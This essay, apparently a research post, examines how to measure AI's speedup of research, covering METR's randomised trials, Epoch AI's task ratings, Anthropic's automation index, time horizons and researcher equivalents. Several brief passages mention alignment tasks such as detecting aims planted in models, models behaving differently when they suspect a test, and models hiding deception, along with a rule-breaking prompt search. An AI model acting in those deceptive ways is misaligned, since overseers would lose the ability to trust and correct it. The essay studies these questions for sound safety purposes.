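An alignment team could easily count its lines of code. Counting the evaluations that a developer used when deciding whether to release a model would be closer to the team's purpose. But that count might stay at zero for months and then rise by one, so a trend would take years to appear. Using a count from before AI as the baseline would also mean attributing to AI the effects of every other change since then, such as new staff or a larger compute budget.

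### Randomised trials

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, each working on an open-source project they already knew, and paid them $150 an hour. They listed jobs they already meant to do, typically taking an hour or two, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each job was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Because the developers had described each job before it was assigned, AI could not influence which jobs ended up in which group, and any systematic difference in time had to come from AI or from how people worked when they could use it.

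Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. Yet they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 minutes with it and felt like about 80. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. It is a large, specialized codebase that its maintainers know well, so one might expect AI from early 2025 to help less there than on a new project.

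The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, which are far more capable. People still cite the gap between felt and measured speed, as Anthropic did in its comments on its own poll. As far as METR knows, no other study has compared the two in the same people on the same measure, so the gap is important evidence, but a single study is a weak basis for correcting other self-reported speedups. Kwa attributes some of the gap to the developers' inexperience with AI, and people who have used agents every day for a year may judge their own speedup more accurately.

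METR began another study in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI could have made no difference, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" about how much the speedup had grown.

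The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR thinks the drop in pay to $50 an hour made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

A trial can understate the speedup from AI if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each by hand and four with AI, and the other two take twenty hours each by hand and two with AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 36 with AI, a speedup of about 2.2. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the rest take 40 hours by hand and 32 with AI, and the speedup falls to 1.25. Random assignment can't correct for this, because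 the developer removes the tasks before assignment.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower limit on the speedup for these developers. The baseline problem complicates that conclusion. Without AI, a developer might never have done the twenty-hour tasks, so counting them in full would overstate the gain in value. A trial that lets people choose their own tasks can miss the work that AI speeds up most, but a trial that made them include everything on their current list would measure uplift on new tasks.

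METR found other faults that it judged less severe. Developers who ran several agents at once could not say how long each task had taken, since they worked on something else while they waited. Some developers wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. One finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each person to use AI for all tasks or for none. The last change would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but it would deter even more of the developers who depend on AI and need more participants to detect the same effect.

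### A trial for an alignment team

These failures suggest a design for measuring the speedup of alignment research. Researchers would work for a fixed amount of time and other people would judge their output, so nobody would have to log hours. Team leaders would first list questions they would want answered whatever tools were available. A random draw would then assign the questions, so nobody could hold back the ones that suited AI.

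Half of the researchers would spend eight weeks on a single question without AI. The others would do two four-week projects, one with AI and one without, in random order. Everyone would have the same compute budget for experiments. At the deadline, each researcher would hand in a report, even if it was incomplete, and an editor would put it into a standard format so that graders could not easily recognise AI-written prose. Experienced alignment researchers would rerun a sample of the experiments, then score each report by how much they would value having it. Extra plots and tools would count only if they improved the answer.

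The eight-week projects are used to convert scores into a speedup. If graders valued the four-week reports written with AI as highly as the eight-week reports written without it, AI would have doubled the researchers' speed on that work. If graders valued the AI-assisted reports no more than four-week reports written without AI, the speedup would be 1, meaning AI saved no time.

The cost depends on how much the quality of research varies for reasons unrelated to AI. A standard formula gives the number of projects needed in each of the three groups:

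n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln s)²

Here s is the true speedup, and σ is the spread in the logarithm of a project's worth. The constants give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level of significance. The formula assumes that a project is worth more in proportion to the work that goes into it. With σ = 0.5, luck and the choice of question typically make a project about 1.6 times better or worse than average. That value is a guess, and a pilot study would have to check it. With a 40-hour week and METR's original rate of $150 an hour, the trial would cost:

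| True speedup | Projects per group | Researchers needed for eight weeks | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 118 | 236 | $11.3 million |
| 1.5 | 24 | 48 | $2.3 million |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | $0.9 million |

The example team could not run the middle version alone, because it would take nearly five teams of that size, or one team about nine months, and by then the AI under test would be out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview followed two months later. Grading and compute would add to the cost.

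Because the trial would use real research questions, the pay would also buy research. The teams would lose the extra work they could have done with AI. In the middle version, researchers would spend 288 weeks working without it. If AI made them 1.5 times faster, they would produce only what they could have produced in 192 weeks with it, so alignment research would lose 96 weeks of AI-assisted work. The loss would be greater if AI were more useful, which gives teams a reason to refuse when the result would matter most.

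Conceptual research would be the hardest to include. Graders agree less about arguments than about experiments, so the scores would vary more. If σ were 1 instead of 0.5, detecting a speedup of 1.5 would take four times as many projects and cost $9.2 million. A trial with a smaller budget would probably include only empirical work, so its result wouldn't apply to conceptual research.

The design also can't recreate how people worked before AI. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that he had not written any code himself for about five months. Taking AI away from people like him would measure how much they now depend on it, which may be more than they have gained since they last coded every day. A few weeks of practice before the trial would reduce the difference, but participants would have to go longer without AI.

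METR has suggested a cheaper test based on what people would give up. The median respondent in its survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, because the answers varied enormously and employers get most of the benefit from the tools. It proposes asking employers instead, and sometimes actually taking the tools away. The example team's leader could name the lowest payment for which the team would work without AI for a month. An outsider would then draw an offer at random, and if it was at least that high, the team would take the money and lose the AI for the month. If the leader's price was too high, the team might miss a good offer, and if it was too low, the team might lose the AI for less than it was worth. The price would still reflect the leader's own opinion of AI, but the leader would have a reason to choose it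 carefully.

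## The share and length of research tasks AI can do

One way to measure AI's usefulness is to list the tasks in a researcher's job and record how independently AI does each one. The automation share is the fraction of tasks that AI does at a chosen level of independence. A developer could decide that AI is useful enough once that share passes, say, one half. This method seems to avoid having to guess how the work would have gone without AI.

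### Epoch AI's task list

Economists already study automation this way, usually with O\*NET, a database of the tasks and skills in about 1,000 American jobs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found the database too coarse for AI research. The first task listed for computer research scientists, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers almost everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a separate task list for AI research.

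Epoch AI compiled more than sixty tasks from earlier literature and its own brainstorming. It grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle at a leading AI company. The category "Run", for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service that delivers models to users stable. When Epoch AI expected AI to automate parts of a task at very different times, it split the task.

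It then rated each task from 0 to 5 based on its estimate of how much current AI automated the task. The last column below applies the scale to an invented alignment task, which is to find out why a detection method missed an aim that researchers had planted in a model.

| Level | Meaning | The invented task at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher does everything |
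| 1: Marginal | AI helps now and then with look-ups, brainstorming or polishing | The researcher asks which statistical test to use |
| 2: Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything | AI plots the results the researcher chose |
| 3: Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | AI sorts the transcripts and drafts explanations, and the researcher decides which to test |
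| 4: Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI runs follow-up experiments and delivers a report, which the researcher checks |
| 5: Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the failure, explains it and repairs the method |

Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt.

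### Anthropic's index

Three months later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, used the scale in an R&D Automation Index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at the "collaborates" level or above. Claude did not work autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes this top level as identifying a problem, working out what to do, and developing, testing and deploying a solution, all without a person.

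Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. It acknowledges that AI companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The records could bias the result even if Claude rated them fairly. An agent logs everything it does, but a researcher can drop a bad idea without recording it, so a rater who sees only the records would tend to overstate AI's share. Anthropic could check for this by having people, including those who did the work, rate a random sample of it, and publishing how often they agreed with Claude. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor the index.

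### Counting tasks and counting hours

A share also needs weights. Twenty-six percent of the work could mean a quarter of the tasks on the list, a quarter of the hours people would have needed, or a quarter of the value. These can be far apart, as the ten-person example team shows. Suppose its work appears on a list of twenty tasks:

| Activity | Number of tasks | Share of tasks | Share of hours |
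|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12 | 60% | 40% |
| Running experiments | 3 | 15% | 20% |
| Analysis | 2 | 10% | 15% |
| Ideas and design | 2 | 10% | 15% |
| Review and writing | 1 | 5% | 10% |

If coding makes up 60% of a team's tasks but only 40% of its hours, an AI that takes over all the coding can make the team at most 1.67 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Mistaking the 60% for a share of hours would give a limit of 2.5 times.

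The share of tasks AI has automated also depends on how the list's author divides the work. If the author splits each of the twelve coding tasks in two, AI has automated 24 of 32 tasks, or 75%, of the team's week. If the author merges the twelve into three, the share for the same week falls to 3 of 11, or 27%. Epoch AI's rule for splitting tasks is sensible if the aim is to see which parts of a job AI can do, but it makes the count depend on what the authors expect AI to automate.

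Weighting by hours solves this problem, and a company could do it with time logs, but hours are a poor measure of a task's importance. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. They said high-level planning takes relatively little time but is crucial to a project's productivity. One participant stressed that the effect of automation might be much greater or much smaller than one would expect from the hours.

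A rating of who does a task doesn't measure how well it is done. Ideas and design take 15% of the example team's hours, so an AI that took them over would speed the team up by a factor of at most 1.18. If the AI's ideas also made each project worth 1.5 times as much, the team would produce 1.76 times as much value as before. If they made each project worth a fifth less, the team would produce 0.94 times as much, even though AI had automated another 15% of its work.

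### What 26% could imply

If Anthropic's 26% figure is a share of hours, and neither Claude's work nor supervising it takes any time, the work Claude leads could speed up the company's research labour by at most 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times.

People still spend time supervising research that AI leads, since the definition of "leads" includes a person who corrects and approves the work. In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of how AI had changed its workforce. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*. Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. A Russian news report on the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), gives Anthropic's estimate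 that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. If supervising the work AI leads takes a quarter of the time people once spent doing it, the bound of 1.35 falls to 1.24.

The larger uncertainty is how much Claude speeds up the work on which it collaborates. The next table shows the speedup of all research labour for different gains on that work. It assumes that Claude leads 26% of the hours and collaborates on 64%, and that the other 10% goes no faster than before.

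| Gain on work where Claude collaborates | Supervising led work is free | Supervising led work takes a quarter of the old time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| 1.5 times faster | 1.90 | 1.69 |
| 2 times faster | 2.38 | 2.06 |
| 3 times faster | 3.19 | 2.64 |

So the 26% that made the headlines may matter less than the 64%, and the index does not give the gain on that part.

An outside investigation supports this reading, with caveats. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Interviewees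 told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people and much less from AI working autonomously. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors).

METR's estimate is of research progress, measured by benchmark scores, rather than labour. METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic said in July that it had not crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the report as evidence that it now has. If she is right, Anthropic may have crossed the threshold while Claude led only about a quarter of the work, so a developer waiting for AI to lead half of it would have noticed late.

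The jump from 1% to 26% may also overstate how much people's work changed. A task counts as either led by Claude or not, so a small gain in reliability can change how it is counted. If a researcher used to spend twelve minutes of each hour joining Claude's pieces together and now spends ten minutes checking a finished result, the task has moved up a level, but the researcher has saved only two minutes.

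Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year. The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the share of work AI leads keeps gaining 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, with the ratio of AI-led to other work multiplying by the same factor every six months, it reaches about 92% by then. Both calculations start from the figures for February and August 2026, and neither accounts for the remaining tasks probably being harder.

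### Work that isn't on the list

Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, objects that a big research project contains a lot of "dark matter" that fits no category. His central examples are taste, the ability to come up with ideas, and other intangibles that developers don't know how to train for. Feedback on ideas is sparse and slow to arrive. Epoch AI tried to address part of this objection by listing decisions that need taste as separate tasks, such as whether to scale up a promising training method. But researchers can only list the decisions they recognise. A researcher who notices that a colleague's result looks too clean, and asks about it over lunch, would probably not think of that as a task.

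Tasks can also become unnecessary. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarises the key findings. AI researchers may not need such memos if they have other ways of sharing what they know, so a company could automate all the research that matters while that task kept a low rating. Epoch AI also accepts that future AI may make progress by methods that look nothing like present research, and a list based on human work would miss that progress.

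Cadillac tasks cause the opposite problem, because they add work to the total. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because it ignores how AI changes what a company works on. Suppose the example team still does its 400 hours of research by hand but also has AI produce dashboards and optional tests that would have taken people 140 hours. If the team counts all 540 hours, AI leads 26% of its work, even though it has saved nobody any time. The baseline problem therefore affects shares as well as speedups.

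The share of code that AI writes has the same weakness. In October 2025 Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive as without AI, because AI lets people generate large amounts of very low-value code with little effort. Amdahl's law would allow a tenfold speedup if writing that code had been 90% of their work.

Paleka also thinks that measures of independence are the wrong thing to track. AI could speed up research a great deal by shortening the time between having an idea and seeing the result, without being able to run a project. He lists tasks that would do this:

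- turning instructions of varying detail into code;
- learning what a particular researcher usually means;
- running experiments and fixing small problems along the way;
- spotting bugs in code and anomalies in data;
- raising the alarm when a run goes wrong.

Such tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and developers can generate plenty of training examples for them. By this argument, the "collaborates" level could be enough for a large acceleration, which is what METR's interviewees described. Owen's interviewees had similar instincts in 2024, when five of the eight suggested measuring how much more productive AI tools make researchers instead of testing what AI agents can do alone.

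### Alignment tasks that need their own rating

Epoch AI built its list to judge how close AI is to automating the research that makes AI more capable. An alignment team also writes code and monitors training runs, but it does little to keep a chatbot online for millions of users. Other parts of its work have no natural place in the list, which follows the workflow of building and running frontier models:

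- finding hidden aims that other researchers have planted in a model;
- finding out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test;
- checking whether a change in training made a model less deceptive or better at hiding deception;
- designing ways for people to judge AI's work when they cannot check the answer;
- deciding whether a safety case still holds for a more capable model.

A general list of research tasks could include parts of alignment research under broad headings, such as designing experiments or running evaluations. A high rating for AI under one of these headings would not show that it can do the alignment version. In an ordinary evaluation of a coding model, the program either works or it doesn't. When researchers test a model for hidden aims and find none, the model may have none or the test may have been too weak, and most of the work is determining which.

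Ten engineers who make models more capable could use the example team's AI and the same twenty-task list and report the same 60%. An alignment index would have to rate alignment tasks separately, preferably with one share for empirical work and another for conceptual work. Suppose 70% of a team's hours are empirical and 30% conceptual, and AI leads 37% of the empirical hours and none of the conceptual ones. The combined figure of 26% would not show that AI leads no work on the questions that are hardest to settle by experiment.

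For some of these tasks, more automation is not clearly better. A mistake AI makes while debugging a training script by itself usually shows up in the next run, but if AI decides by itself whether another AI is deceptive, nobody may find a mistake until after the model's release. A developer might want to keep that task at "leads", or even "collaborates", although the AI could do it alone. But a company that tries to maximise the automation share would have a reason to remove the person.

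### Task length as a threshold

METR's time horizon instead measures how long a task AI can do. The commenter under Clymer's post who expected a large acceleration from AI that could do week-long machine-learning tasks was setting this kind of threshold. The measure is attractive because it puts very different systems on one scale. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could do tasks that take programmers about two seconds, while GPT-5, from 2025, could do tasks that take them about three hours, or about 5,400 times as long.

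The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to do it, not the time the AI spends. METR hired programmers and measured how long they took. One task, which took people about eight hours, was to speed up a trading-strategy testing program by rewriting parts of it to run on graphics chips. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original version of the measure combined three sets of problems. One set had 66 small steps from software work that take a person between one and thirty seconds, and another had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

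METR then fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures. It has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. An AI with a horizon of sixteen hours should therefore fail at half of the sixteen-hour tasks in the test, and also at some much shorter ones.

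What a 50% success rate is worth depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand, the AI succeeds with probability q, and a person needs c hours to find out whether it did. If people redo the failures by hand, the average time per task is c + (1 − q)T, so AI saves time only if c is less than qT. For a sixteen-hour task at 50% success, the results are:

| Checking time | Average time with AI | Speedup |
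|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 hours | 1.8 |
| 3 hours | 11 hours | 1.5 |
| 8 hours | 16 hours | 1.0 |
| 12 hours | 20 hours | 0.8 |

An AI can have the same time horizon in two fields and help them by very different amounts, because its work may take longer to check in one than in the other. A sixteen-hour horizon is very useful when a researcher can check a sycophancy fix by rerunning a benchmark. But checking an argument about whether a safety case still holds may take almost as long as making it, so the same AI could slow that work down.

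METR's tasks are also mostly easy to check. They are well-defined and self-contained, unlike much research. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model, which a benchmark can include, with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success. Length is a poor measure of difficulty for such work. A one-hour meeting to decide whether to trust a surprising result may require years of experience.

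These estimates have become uncertain as AI has improved. For Claude Opus 4.6, Understanding AI gives a range from 5 to 66 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic notes was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A developer therefore could not use METR's present tasks to tell whether its AI had reached a threshold of one working week, or 40 hours.

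Models with high benchmark scores can still fall short on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of benchmark scores. AI can speed up research without meeting that standard, since a draft that Epoch AI would not accept from an employee may still save an hour. The standard is closer to what a developer should require before letting AI write up alignment findings without careful review.

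### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people setting the research priorities. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

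Three working days are 24 hours, which is longer than METR's tests can reliably measure, so outsiders cannot check the claim against METR's time horizons. The definition also allows more human help than METR's tests, in which AI attempts tasks alone. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI gave its agents still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security, a cybersecurity news site. On Epoch AI's scale, the intern's work would be somewhere between "collaborates" and "leads".

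The intern can still be useful if it needs help. If a six-hour task needs one ten-minute correction, the researcher saves nearly all of the time, but the correction may take three hours if it requires reading everything the agent did. The share of tasks that needed help doesn't show how long the interventions took or how many of the failures people noticed only later, so a developer that wanted to use the intern as a usefulness threshold would need to publish both.

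For alignment, much depends on whether a task is "well-defined". Once the example team has chosen a model with a planted aim, six detection methods and a way to score them, the intern could run the comparison over several days. The team would still have to decide whether the comparison was worth running, which depends on whether a planted aim resembles one that might arise by itself in training.

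## Counting AI copies as human researchers

OpenAI's word "intern" suggests that an AI is like a new member of staff. Researcher equivalents quantify that comparison, with one equivalent being the amount of AI work that produces as much research as one human researcher does in the same time. By this definition, AI might count as useful enough for the ten-person example team once it supplied ten equivalents, which on paper would double the team. The idea appeals to planners because a company that has trained one capable AI can run as many copies of it as its chips allow.

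### The basic sum

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The simplest estimate of the number of equivalents is

N = T / k

where T is the number of tokens that all the copies together produce each second, and k is the number of tokens that achieve as much, on average, as one second of a researcher's work.

An early version of this calculation, from a forum for alignment researchers, assumes that a developer spends a year training a model on a quarter of the world's AI chips, as of early 2023, and then runs copies of it on the same chips. The copies would produce about 20 million tokens a second. If 100 tokens a second equals one researcher (k = 100), the copies would match 200,000 researchers at any moment.

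The forum post also estimates how fast each artificial researcher would work. It treats the 100 tokens as ten streams of ten tokens each, written in parallel at about 50 tokens a second. Each stream takes a fifth of a second, so 40,000 artificial researchers would each work five times as fast as a person. They would also work 24 hours a day instead of eight, so each would do 15 months' work in a month. The post arrives at only 15,000 researchers because it counts the longer day in their speed but not in the total.

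The weak point is k, since the figure of 100 was, by the post's own account, more or less made up. If the true figure is 10,000, the 200,000 equivalents fall to 2,000. A team could measure k on a task with a clear result. Suppose an AI uses 3.6 million tokens on a job that takes a person ten hours, or 36,000 seconds. Then k is 100 tokens per second of human work for that job, or 200 if the AI succeeds only half the time and failures are easy to spot. It would be different for another job, and unknown for an argument that nobody can check.

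The post includes several caveats. The work produced with the 100 tokens has to be safe, and developers have to be confident that it is, which is a stricter requirement. If safety depends on people supervising the copies, the number of supervisors and how fast they read may limit the research. The copies would get more done if people had already divided alignment into well-defined problems. The calculation also assigns every chip to the copies, leaving none for customers or experiments.

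### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

The most explicit use of researcher equivalents concerns research that makes AI more capable. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) define AI that fully automates AI research as replacing each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times faster. This multiplies the company's research labour by 900. They chose these figures as a compromise because other reasonable definitions could imply anything from 10 to 100,000 times as much labour.

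Multiplying 30 by 30 gives the amount of labour but hides the difference between parallel and serial uplift. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the speed of software progress (better algorithms, data and training methods, as opposed to more computing power) rises with the number of copies to the power of 0.3, and with their thinking speed to the power of 0.5. Thirty times as many researchers therefore make software progress 2.8 times faster, while researchers who think 30 times faster make it 5.5 times faster. Together they make it about 15 times faster. The same 900-fold increase gives different results if it comes in another form:

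| How each researcher is replaced | Software progress |
|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 7.7 times faster |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 15 times faster |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 30 times faster |

A developer that announces 900 equivalents per researcher could mean any of these. Even the single very fast copy yields far less than a 900-fold gain, because the computing power for experiments doesn't increase and the copy spends most of its time waiting for results.

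Besides this calculation, Davidson and Houlden use surveys of AI researchers, which suggest that software progress would go 10 to 28 times faster. They suspect that their methods overestimate the speedup, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest discoveries. They therefore settle on a median estimate of 8 times faster, with a range from 2 to 32.

### Do equivalents add up?

Adding up equivalents makes sense if ten times as many researchers make ten times as much progress. Suppose instead that progress is proportional to labour raised to a power p, the returns exponent. If the example team grows a hundredfold by adding 990 equivalents, it makes 10 times as much progress with p = 0.5 and about 4 times as much with p = 0.3. Davidson and Houlden's range for extra copies is 0.15 to 0.6, which would mean 2 to 16 times as much progress.

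The exponent is below 1 partly because parallel work involves duplication and waiting. Researchers also share a fixed amount of computing power, so with a hundred times as many people, each would have a hundredth of the chips.

Forecasters have arrived at their exponents in several ways, none very secure. Davidson and Houlden get 0.3 by multiplying 0.5, their assumption about how much of software progress comes from labour rather than experiments, by 0.6, a penalty for working in parallel. They say they are "not aware of good evidence" for the value of the penalty.

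Another method is to ask researchers. The AI 2027 forecast asked AI researchers how much slower they would be with a tenth of their computing power, and the answer was about 40%. If progress follows a power law, that implies an exponent of 0.22 for compute. If the exponents for compute and labour add up to 1, the exponent for labour is 0.78, well above Davidson and Houlden's 0.5.

Redwood Research compared guesses about how many times faster labour must go to double overall AI progress, and each guess also implies an exponent. Ryan Greenblatt's figure of about 5 implies 0.4, the AI Futures model's 8 implies 0.33, and the 40 he inferred from Anthropic's statement implies 0.19. These exponents are for speeding up staff, so adding copies would help even less.

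Epoch AI estimated from historical data that in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. This figure combines the penalty for working in parallel with the tendency of improvements to get harder to find, so it cannot isolate the effect of extra copies. Davidson and Houlden also had to adapt it to the AI they had in mind, raising it to 4 and then lowering it to 1.2, mostly by judgement.

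Kwa's range for parallel labour, 0.1 to 0.35, includes Davidson and Houlden's 0.3. This is weaker support than it seems, because forecasters in this small field read each other's work, and Greenblatt gave feedback on Davidson and Houlden's paper. Some evidence also suggests that returns are better than these exponents imply. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's models from improving over the next twelve months, and Mowshowitz takes this to mean that there are no strong diminishing returns so far. But METR is not confident in its conclusion, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

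None of these estimates covers alignment research. Estimating an exponent from history requires a record of effort and a unit of progress. In computer vision, progress can be measured by the computing power needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Alignment has no equivalent, and counting papers would measure activity rather than progress. Suppose the number of researchers working on sycophancy quadrupled while models' sycophancy scores halved. The models would also have changed over that period, so nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the extra researchers.

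For benchmark work, a team could measure the exponent by giving the same problem and the same total computing power for experiments to groups of 1, 3, 9 and 27 agents, then comparing their progress. For the rest of alignment, it is unclear whether extra labour counts for more or less than in capabilities research. It might count for more because the field is small and conceptual work needs few chips, or for less if each result determines which question to ask next.

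### Copies make the same mistakes

Ten people reviewing an experiment are useful partly because they make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 30% chance of overlooking a flaw in its design. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will overlook it about six times in a million. If an AI has the same 30% chance and its copies always overlook the same things, ten copies will also miss the flaw 30% of the time, so the nine extra copies add nothing.

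Real AIs are somewhere between these extremes, but perhaps closer to the second. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different developers (GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini) made forecasts on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

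A standard formula shows what this does to a crowd. If n forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation ρ, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A thousand people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about five independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, a thousand forecasters are worth 1.3.

Taking a vote doesn't help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer for 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

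AI models may make more similar errors as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models with the same developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that similarity increased with ability, and harder questions explained little of the trend. Both studies compared different models, mostly on questions with known answers. Copies of one model probably resemble each other at least as closely, though developers could give them different instructions or evidence to make them disagree more.

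Shared errors do much less harm when copies divide the work, since a thousand copies running different experiments still produce a thousand results. They do more harm when copies also choose the method or check each other's conclusions, because errors are then more likely to go undetected, as Bowkis and colleagues fear. But a person who discovers a shared blind spot can warn every copy at once, which is easier than correcting a thousand people who each make different mistakes.

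### Many average researchers and one excellent one

In Davidson and Houlden's definition, each of the 30 copies matches the average human researcher at a company. Davidson and Houlden expect the best researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones, so their definition does not treat ability and numbers as interchangeable.

The difference could be large when progress depends on one very good idea. As a simple model, suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and solving a problem takes an idea four standard deviations better than an average researcher's typical idea. An average researcher has an idea that good about once in 32,000 attempts. If an excellent researcher's typical idea is three standard deviations better than the average researcher's, about one attempt in six succeeds. It would take thousands of average researchers to replace that person, and somebody would still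 have to recognise the one good idea among 32,000. If the average researchers are copies of the same AI, their ideas may be so similar that none of them ever has the good one.

The bell curve is an assumption, and research often needs many ordinary ideas instead of one extraordinary one. Still, a commenter under Kwa's post described something similar in software. AI let the commenter's team test more product ideas at lower cost, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

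An average over tasks can also hide the work that AI cannot do. Suppose AI does everything on the example team except ideas and design, and supplies 1,000 equivalents on each task it can do. The average weighted by hours is 850 equivalents. But by Amdahl's law, the 60 hours that people still spend on ideas and design limit the team to 6.7 times its old speed.

Some claims about whole companies have this problem. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic describes a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, while people keep control of the direction. Each employee would then do the work of 100 to 1,000 people. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so the gain would depend on how much reviewing those 100 people could do or were willing to give up.

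Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that AI will have very different strengths and weaknesses from human researchers. They suggest counting AI as 30 fast copies per person if it affects the pace of progress as much as that many copies would. This avoids the problem of uneven ability, but it requires measuring the pace of progress first. The number of equivalents then only restates a speedup, so a planner cannot use it to predict one.

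### Alignment problems that reward numbers

Copies are most useful when they can make many attempts at once and successes are easy to recognise. For example, suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes a model break its rules. A person who tries 100 prompts has a 1% chance of finding such a failure, while copies that try 30,000 have a 95% chance. This assumes that the prompts vary enough to include the dangerous ones and that the failure is recognisable, which may be harder for a subtly dishonest answer than for instructions for making a weapon.

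Replication should also scale well. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Copies could rerun every published alignment experiment each time a new model came out, which few people would want to do. Rerunning the code would reveal calculation errors but not a flawed test for deception, which would reproduce the same results.

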